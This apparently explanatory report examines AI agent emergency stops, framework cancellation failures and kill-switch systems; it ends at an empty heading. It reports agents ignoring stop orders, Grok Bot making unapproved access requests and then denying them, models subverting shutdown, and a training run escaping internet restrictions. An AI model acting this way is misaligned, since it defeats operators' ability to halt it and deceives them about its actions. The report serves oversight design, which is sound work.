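# Emergency stops for AI agents that send messages: why queued messages still go out, and how to correct them

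## What an emergency stop does and how a message travels from agent to reader

An emergency stop for an AI agent is a control that lets a person halt the agent while it is working. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, and companies increasingly let such agents send email, texts and chat messages. When a person halts an agent, some of its messages may still be on their way, held in systems that the stop does not reach, and others have already arrived. The term "kill switch" covers both blocking messages that have not gone out yet and correcting messages that people have received, but these two jobs need different tools and often different people.

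### The Hawaii missile alert

A false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018, which did not involve AI, showed that one of the two jobs can be done without the other. At 8:07 that morning, an officer of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, who said they had mistaken a drill for a real attack, sent an alert to phones, radios and television stations across the state. It warned of an inbound ballistic missile, told people to seek shelter at once and said that this was not a drill. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, that the four national wireless carriers passed the alert on within seconds. The carriers had no discretion to question an alert.

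*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation of the FCC's preliminary findings, gives a minute-by-minute account. By 8:09 the agency's director had told the governor that the alert was false. At 8:12, five minutes after the mistake, the agency finished blocking the alert by cancelling it, which instructed downstream equipment to stop repeating the message. The cancellation did not send an "all clear" or remove the message from any screen, so the public had no way of knowing that the alert had been cancelled.

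Correcting the alert took far longer. The agency posted a denial on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20, but its staff did not meet to discuss sending a second message over the alerting systems until 8:27. At 8:30 they called the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national alert gateway, and within 45 seconds everyone on the line agreed on the category of message to use. The correction reached phones and broadcasters at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. According to Civil Beat's *Tick Tock of Terror* (2018), FEMA said afterwards that Hawaii had not needed its approval.

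Brigadier General Kenneth Hara, who reviewed the episode for the governor, named the lack of any system for responding to a false alert as the main cause of the delay (Hara, 2018, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*). Hara writes that staff had to create an event code, the label that identifies the type of message to alerting equipment. In Wiley's account, they picked an existing one. Either way, staff were working out how to send a correction while the public waited for it. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the 38-minute delay. McGinnis asked for clear protocols "for not just cancellation, but also for prompt correction", over the same systems that carried the false alert.

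Hawaii is an extreme case because a single message reached nearly everyone within seconds, so the cancellation had few deliveries left to block. When an agent writes to people one at a time, a stop can block many more, but some people need a correction while others are still about to receive the error.

### Agents, tool calls, runs and frameworks

Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent takes actions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) attributes this difference to a loop in which software reads the model's output as a set of actions, tools carry out those actions, and the results go back to the model, which chooses what to do next.

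A tool is a function that a developer makes available to the model, such as looking up a booking or sending an email. A tool call is the model's structured request to use a tool, and it includes the tool's name and the necessary details, such as an email's address and text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that other code, not the model, performs the operation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) tells builders to treat the model's reply as a request and never as a decision. A stop can therefore intervene between the request and its execution.

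The customer does not always control that point. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and these have usually finished before the customer's program sees that the model asked for them. A single reply can also contain several calls, and OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to assume that it does. A program may start these calls at the same time, so holding one back does not stop the others.

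A run is one execution of an agent on one task, which an operator can cancel as a unit. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a cycle in which the program calls the model, inspects the output, executes any tool calls and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer with no further tool calls. A developer who cancels a run partway through can later resume the unfinished turn from its saved state.

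Few companies write this loop from scratch. An agent framework, such as LangGraph, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK, is a ready-made library that supplies it, usually along with controls to pause a run for human approval, cancel it or impose a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) describes what people expect of these controls. For cancellation, they expect that once the caller has seen that the run has stopped, it will have no further effect outside the agent's own program, such as sending an email. None of the six frameworks Khan tested met the full set of expectations.

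### The path of a message

Suppose an airline uses an agent to email passengers whose flights are cancelled. Each message passes through seven stages, and different people can stop it at different stages.

1. The model proposes a call. It has produced text that names the email tool, a passenger's address and a notice of cancellation. Nothing outside the program has changed, and the airline can simply have its software drop the request.

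2. The framework starts the call. The tool's code is now running, and the framework can halt it only if that code allows interruption. In this airline's system the tool has a small task. It places the message in a job queue, a stored list of tasks that separate worker programs carry out later, and reports back at once. The model moves on to the next passenger.

3. A worker takes the message from the queue. Up to this moment the airline's engineers can delete the job or switch off the workers. Cancelling the agent's run does neither of these things unless somebody has built a link between the two, because the workers are separate programs and need nothing more from the agent. Once a worker has the message, only a check in the worker's own code, or in something between the worker and the outside world, can hold it back.

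4. The mail provider, a company that delivers email for others, accepts the message. When one mail server hands a message to another, the accepting server answers with a numerical code. That answer carries an obligation, which Bernstein's reference on the mail protocol spells out: the server takes responsibility for delivering the message or for notifying the return address. The airline can now ask the provider to hold the message, if the provider offers such a service, but it can no longer hold the message itself.

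5. The receiving server stores the message. It may get there by way of several intermediate machines, as the IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the email transport standard, describes. Each operator along the way controls only what sits on its own machines. After the last handover the passenger's mail service can still filter the message or put it in quarantine, and neither the airline nor its provider has authority over that decision.

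6. The passenger reads it. Before this, a recall (an attempt to remove a delivered message from the recipient's view) might work if the passenger's mail system cooperates. It cannot make anyone forget what they have read.

7. The passenger acts, perhaps by buying a seat on another airline or by staying at home. Only the passenger can stop this step. What the airline can contribute is a correction notice, a further message explaining that the earlier one was wrong and what to do, and it has to arrive in time.

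The release point is the moment after which the sender alone can no longer prevent the effect. The airline's email reaches it at stage four. Khan calls it the commit point and gives the same example, an email handed off for delivery. It depends on the sender's control over the message, not on elapsed time. A message that has sat in the airline's own queue for three hours is still before its release point, while one that the provider accepted a second ago is past it. In this system, the agent's tool reports success before the release point, at stage two.

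What an agent can do after an action takes effect depends on the action. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that separates running a tool from making its effect final, gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel and pay a fee, but it cannot take back the confirmation email. Cancelling the hotel is a compensation, meaning a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The nearest equivalent for a message is a correction notice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) groups irreversible messages with irreversible payments and physical actions, and rates compensation for them as useful but weaker than prevention. Blocking a message before it leaves is therefore worth more than any correction, but it is no longer possible once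 the message has passed its release point.

### Messages whose fate is uncertain

In principle, a message has either passed the release point or not, but the sender cannot always determine which. A send is in flight when it has started but the sender has not yet established whether it succeeded or failed. This normally lasts a moment, but it can last much longer. *RFC 5321*, the email transport standard (Klensin, 2008), sets a ten-minute timeout for the final reply after the sending machine has transmitted a message.

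If the confirmation never comes, the send is marked "outcome unknown" because it may or may not have happened. Suppose the provider accepts a cancellation notice, but the connection breaks before its reply reaches the worker. The worker would also get no reply if the connection had broken before the provider accepted the notice, so it can't distinguish the two cases. When testing recovery methods, Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately caused failures of this kind, after the action took effect but before the tool replied.

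Retrying an unconfirmed send risks giving the passenger the same notice twice. An idempotency key reduces this risk. It is a label that stays the same each time a program retries an action, so the receiving system can recognise and discard duplicates if it checks the key. The key does not help after a stop order, when the airline does not want to retry but still has to know who received the notice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* addresses a related problem, the limits on what agents may spend or use, by counting an uncertain effect against the limit until somebody establishes what happened. Applying the same caution to messages means listing an unconfirmed send as possibly delivered.

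### The airline's false cancellations

Suppose the airline's agent mistakenly begins emailing 6,000 passengers that their flights are cancelled, when only 600 of them have lost their flights and the other 5,400 notices are false. The agent composes 10 messages a second and would finish the list in ten minutes. The workers hand only 7.2 messages a second to the mail provider, so the queue between the agent and the workers grows by 2.8 messages every second. An operator notices the error and gives the stop order, the instruction to halt, at 120 seconds. It takes effect at 125 seconds.

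If the agent and workers started together and the provider accepts each message immediately, the agent has composed 1,200 messages when the operator orders the stop. The provider has accepted 864 of them, and 336 are still in the queue. A dashboard that counts successful tool calls would show 1,200 emails sent, so an operator who trusted it might not realize that the airline could still delete 336 of them.

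Another 4,800 passengers are on the list, but the agent has not yet written their messages. Halting the agent protects them, except for any it writes to in the five seconds before the order takes effect. The 336 messages in the queue will still go out unless someone also stops the workers. It is too late to stop the other 864, so the airline has to find out which of those passengers received a false notice and tell them it was false. Of the 6,000 passengers, 600 really do have cancelled flights, so a stop that holds back every message also holds back true ones.

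## How the stop order reaches the agent and what is sent before it takes effect

The airline's operator gave the stop order at 120 seconds, and it took effect at 125. The length of that delay depends largely on how the order is sent. An operator can type a message for the model to read, set a flag (a stored value that the agent's program checks from time to time), use the operating system to end the program, or send a command to a central service that the agent depends on. A typed message is the easiest to send, because the chat window is already open, but it usually works only if the model follows it.

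### Typing a stop into the conversation

A model receives text only when the program running it sends a request, so anything the operator types while the model is writing a reply or tools are running has to wait. Joshi divides an agent's work into steps and turns. In a step, the program queries the model once and runs any tools the reply calls for. A turn lasts from the message that starts the work until the program returns control to the person, and in Joshi's own program it can last up to about 100 steps.

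Some programs hold new messages to the agent until its turn ends. This works for a follow-up question, but a stop order has to wait for the work it is meant to stop. If the airline's agent handles the whole passenger list in one turn, a "stop" typed at 120 seconds reaches the model at 600 seconds, after it has composed all 6,000 emails. By then the mail provider has accepted 4,320 of them, and the other 1,680 are in the job queue.

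Other programs add the new message to the next request they send to the model, which developers call steering. The stop order then waits only for the current step to finish, rather than for the end of the list. That step can still take a while if a single reply from the model calls for fifty emails. What happens next still depends on the model's response, because the order reaches it as text alongside its original task.

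Some programs also check what the user types against a short list of commands. If the message matches one, the program halts the agent itself, as a stop button would, without relying on the model to stop. The match may have to be exact, so "stop" might halt the agent while "please stop doing that" goes to the model as ordinary conversation.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran into several of these problems in February 2026, though her agent was deleting email rather than sending messages. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to",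 but the agent later began to delete everything in that inbox.

People who commented on the incident blamed compaction, the step in which a program replaces older conversation with a summary because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. The inbox was large enough to fill the available space, and the program compressed the part of the conversation that included Yue's instruction to wait. The agent kept working on the task without that instruction.

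Yue twice told the agent to stop, in different words each time, but it carried on and her email kept disappearing. She then ran to the Mac Mini that hosted the agent and stopped it by ending its processes. The program may have held her two messages until the end of the turn, or they may have reached the model, which continued anyway. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the plain word "stop". If so, she could have halted the agent from the chat window, but she would have needed to know the exact wording.

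Afterwards, the agent saved Yue's instruction in a memory file that survives compaction. That helps with a standing rule such as "ask me first", but a stop order has to work immediately. Instructions can also be lost without compaction. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had been worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them for this had helped. It also added a monitor that watches for signs that an agent is bypassing a user's constraint and can pause the session without the agent's agreement.

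### Agents that acknowledge the order and continue

Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes a November 2026 case in which an agent agreed to stop something and then did it anyway. The agent was Grok Bot, an xAI assistant used by staff at NewCore, a security company. One employee declined four times in an afternoon when it offered to perform recurring tasks. It replied, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins." The next morning it again tried to reach the employee's connected apps, including Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar. Over five days, two Grok Bot agents made 31 requests that their owners had not approved, some of them while the owners' laptops were off. When an employee asked about this, the bot denied making any requests and claimed to have been idle overnight.

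xAI confirmed that the requests came from a built-in feature that starts background check-ins without a message from the user. The employee had given the instruction in a conversation, but the conversation evidently did not control the feature that kept waking the agent. None of the requests got through, because NewCore sends its agents' requests through a gateway that rejects any request the user does not approve within three minutes. xAI has since let administrators turn the check-ins off, though they are still on by default. These agents were seeking access to company data, but a messaging agent that wakes on a schedule could start sending again in the same way.

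*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how often agents stop when ordered to partway through a task. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes using commands it chose, then write a summary. In trials with a stop order, the order came after the agent's first or second command and told it to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The order appeared at the end of a command's output in half of these trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

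Munirathinam first tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and neither stopped in any of 40 trials. They ran an average of about 2.5 more commands after the order, which was essentially the rest of the job. The agents never mentioned the order when it came in command output. They acknowledged it in all 20 trials in which it came through the conversation, but tended to do so only after finishing the check and writing the summary. Operators therefore can't assume that an agent that acknowledges a stop order has stopped.

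A model has good reason to ignore orders in a tool's output, because attackers plant instructions there. Munirathinam accepts that a malicious server could manipulate an agent with a false halt message. This risk does not explain the 20 trials in which the order came through the conversation.

When Munirathinam repeated the server check with the stop order in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Six models then attempted a simulated task. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, while none of the other five stopped in more than 5 of 20. Together, the six models stopped in 28 of 120 trials, or 23%.

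Newer models have replaced most of those in the experiment, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current agents stop. The trials were also few, and a harmless server check gives an agent little reason to think that finishing would hurt anyone. The large differences between models are more informative, because they mean that an operator has to test the particular model in use. Munirathinam also cites a 2025 study by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials. Several models in that study subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in some cases up to 97% of the time, even though the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown.

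Agents were more likely to stay away from a server than to stop work they had begun. When a login notice barred automated users, four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. Munirathinam's explanation is that the agent has not yet done any work and sees the notice before anything else. The airline's operator, however, discovers the mistake when the agent has already worked through hundreds of emails on its list.

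A stop order that depends on the agent's cooperation is a request, so the operator also needs a way to halt the agent if it does not comply. The request is still worth making if it causes no delay, because a cooperative agent can leave its work in a safe state and report what it has done.

### Stopping the program or cutting off what it needs

A program that uses a stop flag checks a stored value before each model request and tool call, and exits if someone has set it to "stop". The delay can be as long as the interval between two checks, so a program waiting for a tool that takes 40 seconds may not check the flag for 40 seconds. A flag also fails wherever a developer has forgotten to include a check. Joshi's rule is that no new tool or request should start after a stop. Joshi's own program passed the test of that rule but failed the wider checklist item on stopping, which requires every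 tested part to pass. The airline's workers would need to check the flag too.

Munirathinam tested a related control, in which the program searches every tool result for the halt order and ends the agent's loop when it finds one. The control stopped the agent in all 120 trials with an order, with no further tool actions, and never stopped an agent in the 60 trials without one. Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model never gets another turn. The trials confirmed that the code worked with six real models. The same models took 195 further actions in total when they were only asked to stop. The control cannot stop an agent running outside that loop.

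Yue sent the stop order through the operating system. On most computers, an operator can send a process a signal to finish up and exit, or one that ends it immediately. A frozen program may not respond to the first kind. The second is fast, but it ends only the processes the operator selects. The airline's workers would keep sending, and if the company uses software that restarts crashed programs, the agent might start again by itself. Ending a program abruptly can also destroy its record of the messages it was sending, which leaves the operator with more messages marked "outcome unknown".

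A central service can stop an agent without reaching its program. OpenAI's *Control Room*, introduced in November 2026 for the company's research jobs, halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job gets an identification number when it starts and sends that number with every request to a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone orders the job to stop, Control Room refuses its requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses requests from every job.

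The 35-second delay is a maximum, and it comes from caching (storing recent answers for reuse). The software handles too many requests to check with Control Room each time, so a job may continue briefly on an earlier permission. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. It put the check in the software that runs the models because research teams constantly write and change their own job code, while nearly all requests for model output pass through a few shared routes. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI also searches continuously for model-running software that lacks the check or has it switched off.

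Cutting off the model does not necessarily stop the program using it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a research process may keep running after it loses access to model output. If a messaging agent's program had already received a reply containing fifty email calls, it could still carry them out. Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says it can also quickly withdraw the models it serves to customers, but it has not published how long that takes.

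Some services block the agent's access to tools instead. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs, such as its keys to other systems. This could prevent the airline's agent from using the email tool even if the model kept issuing calls to it. But if the workers log in to the mail provider with their own credentials, they can keep sending the queued emails.

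### The time before anyone gives the order

OpenAI's 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, and people can take far longer to decide to give one. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to reach an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI, a monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until staff shut it down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", and that this had caused confusion over whether it should have been stopped.

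OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set out a rule for such decisions a month earlier, in August. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they are still unsure by then, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so an hour may pass between detection and the pause even if staff meet both targets.

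OpenAI wrote these rules for research and training, and the airline could not wait that long. At 7.2 messages a second, the mail provider would accept all 6,000 in under 14 minutes. An agent that sends messages this quickly needs either an operator who can halt it on suspicion or an automatic limit. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

A feature called a kill switch can take days to act. One example is Kill Switch from ServiceNow, which makes software for running business processes. *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) explains that the feature is meant to catch agents that run up charges by processing the same records over and over. Once a day, with the standard settings, it checks for at least 25 records that have each set off the same agent five times in 24 hours. If it finds them, it emails a warning to the people responsible, and by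 default it does nothing more. If an administrator has switched on enforcement, it disables the trigger, the rule that starts the agent, on the third consecutive day of the problem.

The feature may control costs well, but it would not help the airline. The false cancellations would be over long before the daily check, and they would not trigger a warning if each passenger's record set off the agent only once.

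### Counting the messages that escape

An operator can estimate how many messages will leave after the stop order by adding three quantities:

*N* = (*r* × *d*) + *c* + *q*

Here *r* is the send rate, *d* is the delay between the order and the moment it takes effect, *c* is the number of calls in flight at that moment, and *q* is the number of queued messages that the stop does not reach.

The send rate must be measured where messages pass the release point. For the airline, that is the 7.2 messages a second that the mail provider accepts, not the 10 a second that the agent composes. Some calls in flight may become orphans, which go through after the caller has learned that the run is cancelled. Counting all calls in flight gives a cautious, possibly high estimate, since some may fail. The last quantity depends on which programs the order stops, and is zero if it stops both the agent and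 the workers.

The provider has accepted 864 messages when the airline's operator gives the order. It accepts another 7.2 × 5 = 36 in the next five seconds, for a total of 900. The example assumes that the provider accepts each message immediately, so there are no calls in flight to add. Meanwhile, the job queue grows from 336 messages to 350. If the order stops only the agent, those 350 will go out too.

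The same calculation gives very different results for other kinds of stop:

| What the order stops | Delay | Accepted during the delay | Left in the queue and still sent | Total after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and workers | 5 seconds | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Agent only | 5 seconds | 36 | 350 | 386 |
| Agent and workers | 35 seconds | 252 | 0 | 252 |
| Agent only, by a typed message held until the turn ends | 480 seconds | 3,456 | 1,680 | 5,136 |

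A stop order that takes effect in five seconds but reaches only the agent lets out more messages than one that takes 35 seconds but also reaches the workers. If the airline starts with the first kind, extending the order to the workers would prevent 350 emails, while removing the five-second delay would prevent only 50, the number the agent composes in that time. Noticing the error sooner would help even more. If the operator had given the order at 60 seconds instead of 120, the provider would have accepted 432 fewer messages before the order.

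The formula counts messages, so it can understate the number of people affected. Each of the airline's emails goes to one passenger, but a single post in a company chat channel can reach thousands of people. For an agent that posts to large groups, one call in flight may matter more than everything else in the calculation.

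## Actions that finish after the agent framework reports a stop

Some tool calls keep running after an agent's run is cancelled, because cancelling the run does not by itself stop the code that sends an email. Khan measured this in six frameworks. Depending on the framework and how the developer wrote the tool, the tool can send an email while a person is still deciding whether to approve the agent's plan, send it twice when the agent resumes, or send it after the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout.

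Suppose for now that the agent's email tool sends each message to the mail provider without using a job queue. In that case, the email passes its release point while the tool is running.

### Four requirements for a stop

Khan turns what operators expect of stop controls into four requirements. They apply to "gated" effects, meaning those that a control is supposed to hold back:

- Between a pause for approval and the person's decision, no gated effect of the run happens.
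- An effect that the person rejects never happens.
- After a paused run resumes, each effect happens at most once.
- Once the caller (the person or program that started the run) has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run happens.

No framework has a specification that guarantees all this, so Khan infers the requirements from practitioners' guides, the frameworks' documentation and the names of the controls. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes its approval control as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", and its main example pauses before sending an email. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch between what operators are led to expect and what happens, and leaves the maintainers to judge which are bugs.

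Khan wrote small programs that ran a fixed workflow in each framework without a language model, using a log entry in place of the email. The log recorded when and how many times each effect happened, and Khan had decided in advance what would count as a violation. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments. Tests like these can establish that a failure exists and what causes it, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

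The six frameworks were LangGraph, LangGraph.js (its JavaScript version), the OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI, LlamaIndex Workflows and Microsoft Agent Framework (the successor to AutoGen). CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so the approval tests did not apply to it.

### An email sent during the approval pause

Suppose the airline requires an employee's approval before its agent cancels a booking. For one passenger, the model's reply calls for cancelling the booking and emailing the passenger to say so. The framework starts both actions in the same step. The cancellation pauses for approval, but the email doesn't need approval, so it goes out. Once the step ends, the employee can answer the request. The employee sees that the flight is running and rejects the cancellation, but the passenger already has an email saying the booking was cancelled.

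Khan calls this a sibling leak, because the two actions are siblings within one step. It occurred in all five frameworks that request approval before an action. A single coding mistake is unlikely to be the cause, because these frameworks run actions in parallel in quite different ways. LangGraph works through rounds of branches, LlamaIndex responds to events, Microsoft's framework passes messages between parts of the workflow, and the OpenAI Agents SDK carries out several tool calls from one reply.

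In every failing test, the other action finished before the framework returned control to anyone who could submit a decision, so a quicker employee could not have stopped it. Khan tried five pause lengths in LangGraph, from zero to two seconds, and the action went ahead in all 20 repetitions of each. In a separate demonstration, the action, a real web request, reached a local server 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

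To find out which actions still happen during a pause, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight parts and one approval check. All 577 actions that shared a step with the check happened during the pause. None of the 331 actions on other branches in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the check on its own path. The pause prevents LangGraph from starting another step, but it does not interrupt the current one.

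A LangGraph developer can use this result by putting an approval check before the email on the same path. Moving the email to a later step on another branch gives weaker protection. The email will wait during the pause, but sending it doesn't depend on the employee's decision, so it may go out when the run resumes even if the employee said no. When the model chooses which calls to combine, the developer can't arrange them in advance.

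Parallel branches are meant to be independent, and Khan accepts that an approval on one should not generally hold up the others, but argues that an operator who attaches an approval to an irreversible action expects that action to wait. In the airline's case, the framework did hold the booking cancellation, which the airline had marked for approval. The airline's mistake was to leave the email unmarked because it changes no booking, even though the email announces a decision that nobody has made yet.

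The leak is also hard to remove without a tradeoff. Khan argues that a framework has three options when several actions in a step can take effect independently and an approval suspends only its own branch. It can make every action with outside effects wait until all the approvals in the step are settled, which gives up much of the benefit of running them in parallel. It can let some of them leak. Or it can require permission for each effect from a component that does not follow the step's schedule. Khan's own repair, a release gate, is based on this third option.

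### An email sent twice when the run resumes

An approval pause can also cause an agent to send a correct email twice. Suppose one part of a LangGraph workflow emails a passenger and then asks an employee to approve a new booking. LangGraph saves the state of the run and pauses. When the employee approves, perhaps the next morning, LangGraph reruns that part from the beginning, and the passenger gets the same email again.

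Both versions of LangGraph do this, and the behavior is documented. The OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework avoid it by storing the results of completed work with the paused run, and LlamaIndex restores the progress of each step. Khan could not test CrewAI, which could not save the state of a run that used tools.

On resuming, LangGraph re-ran the part containing the approval check in all 1,000 random workflows, but it did not repeat effects that other parts had completed. If a developer puts the email in its own part of the workflow, before the part that asks for approval, the workflow should send it only once.

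That precaution does not cover crashes. Khan found that under one of LangGraph's settings for saving state, a shared pool of threads writes the record of a finished task and the new saved state in no guaranteed order. If the program crashes during these writes, it may repeat the finished task when it restarts. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the task and another did not. Other developers reproduced the duplication, and contributors have proposed fixes. Ending an agent's process through the operating system, as Yue did, interrupts the program in much the same way, so an agent halted this way could resend some messages when it restarts.

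### An email sent after cancellation

An emergency stop usually cancels the run, so this failure matters most to the airline's operator. The agent calls the email tool, and the framework starts the tool in a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program. When the operator cancels the run, the framework reports that it is cancelled, but the thread keeps going and hands the email to the provider, so the email becomes an orphan. This happened in all five Python frameworks.

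In Python, an action can finish after the framework reports a stop because the language has no safe, general way to stop a thread from outside. Frameworks often run a tool in a thread if its developer wrote it in the ordinary synchronous style, where each operation has to finish before the next one starts. Otherwise a slow tool would hold up the whole agent. Cancelling the run ends the framework's wait for the thread's result, but the thread keeps running.

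Python can cancel a coroutine, a function that pauses at marked points, such as while it waits for a server to reply. To cancel it, Python raises an error at one of these points, so the code after that point normally does not run. When Khan wrote the same tool as a coroutine, LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework all cancelled it cleanly.

Even this protects only emails that have not left. Cancelling a coroutine while it waits for the provider's answer leaves the send "outcome unknown".

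JavaScript programs on servers usually run in Node, which represents unfinished work with promises, placeholders for results that will arrive later. Node cannot interrupt the work behind a promise. A developer can pass the tool an abort signal, but the signal works only if the tool's code responds to it. In Khan's test, LangGraph.js acknowledged the abort, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards, even though the tool followed the same logic as the one Python cancelled cleanly.

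Whether a stop prevents an email from going out can therefore depend on the language and style in which the tool was written, and an operator pressing a stop button can't see either. Newer releases have not necessarily changed this. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols from their official documentation and released software. It reports that version 0.24.0 of the OpenAI Agents SDK cancels asynchronous tools at the next point where they wait, but does not stop synchronous ones. Khan found the same difference in the earlier version 0.17.7.

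The problem grows when the tool runs in someone else's program. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Cancelling a call then means sending the service a request. Under the protocol's July 2026 revision, quoted by Zhan and colleagues, the receiver may ignore that request and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". An airline that used an outside email service this way would need to ask the service's operator what a cancellation does.

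#### False reports of an aborted command

A late effect does more damage when the program reports that it did not happen. Joshi's own program did this when running in a mode that carries out one task and exits. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C to interrupt the program while the agent was running a 30-second command. The program immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion". But the command ran to the end and made its change, and the program then exited with the code that normally signals success. This happened in all three trials.

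If the command had been sending an email, a list of recipients compiled from the program's reports would have omitted someone who received it. Surprisingly, a more abrupt stop worked better. When Joshi killed the part of the program that ran the agent, the command also stopped in all 3 trials. This isn't a general rule, because Joshi has seen commands in other agent programs keep running after a crash and finish later.

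#### Other agents that have already read the error

Cancelling an agent also doesn't stop other agents that have already received its output. If the airline's agent has passed its mistaken list of cancelled flights to a second agent that sends texts, the second agent will keep texting passengers after the first one is halted.

Zhan and colleagues tested ways to prevent harmful actions in scripted teams of seven agents after one agent produced a faulty result. In tests using A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, cancelling only the faulty agent prevented every later harmful action in 12 of 42 runs. Blocking that agent's output never prevented them all, because other agents had already read it. Cancelling every agent prevented them all in all 42 runs, but it also lost all the sound work at risk.

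Cancelling the whole run in LangGraph also prevented all later harmful actions, in 18 of 18 runs. This is consistent with the orphans that Khan found, because only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions in Zhan and colleagues' workflows had been issued by the time of the alert, so there was very little under way that could finish after the cancellation. LangGraph can also return to a saved state from before the fault and run everything after it again. This prevented harmful actions equally well, but it repeated 25 actions that had already taken effect outside the system, which would have meant duplicate messages if those actions had been emails.

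### An email that finishes after its timeout

A time limit is a stop order set in advance. Suppose the airline allows each email call 30 seconds and the mail provider is slow. At 30 seconds the framework reports a timeout, but the tool keeps running and sends the email at 35 seconds. If the agent has treated the timeout as a failure and tried again, the passenger gets two emails.

The frameworks differed more on this test than on any other. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft Agent Framework, the effect happened after the reported timeout. In LlamaIndex, nothing happened after the timeout. Microsoft's framework and the Python version of LangGraph had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program, as a developer would have to.

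CrewAI let the tool finish before reporting a timeout. This technically met the requirement that nothing happen after the report, but the caller waited past the deadline and then received an error even though the email had gone out.

The OpenAI Agents SDK stops asynchronous tools at the deadline and does not allow developers to set its built-in time limit on synchronous tools. This restriction is inconvenient, but developers learn while writing the program that the limit would not work, before an operator relies on it in an emergency. Joshi's program lacked this protection. It reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running, made its change and kept the agent's turn open for 45 seconds.

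### Results by framework

This table gives Khan's results for all six frameworks. "Clean" means that the framework met the requirement.

| Framework | Sibling action during an approval pause | Earlier action when the run resumes | Tool in a thread after cancellation | Asynchronous tool after cancellation | Tool still running at a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Goes ahead | Repeats | Finishes late | Clean | Finishes late |
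| LangGraph.js | Goes ahead | Repeats | Does not apply | Finishes late | Finishes late |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Goes ahead | Clean | Finishes late | No result | Clean |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Goes ahead | Clean | Finishes late | Clean | Finishes late |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Goes ahead | Clean | Finishes late | Clean | Clean, or refuses the time limit |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | No result | Finishes late | No result | Finishes, then the timeout is reported |

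The clean results show that a framework can avoid repeated emails and late timeouts, but no framework in the table has solved the sibling leak or thread cancellation.

Khan considers the sibling leak the most serious failure because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval, and considers late effects less serious because each involves a single call in flight. Late effects should worry an operator giving a stop order more, because the operator is cancelling a run, not answering an approval request. An agent that has started fifty email calls in parallel threads could leave fifty orphaned calls.

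### How often the approval leak happens

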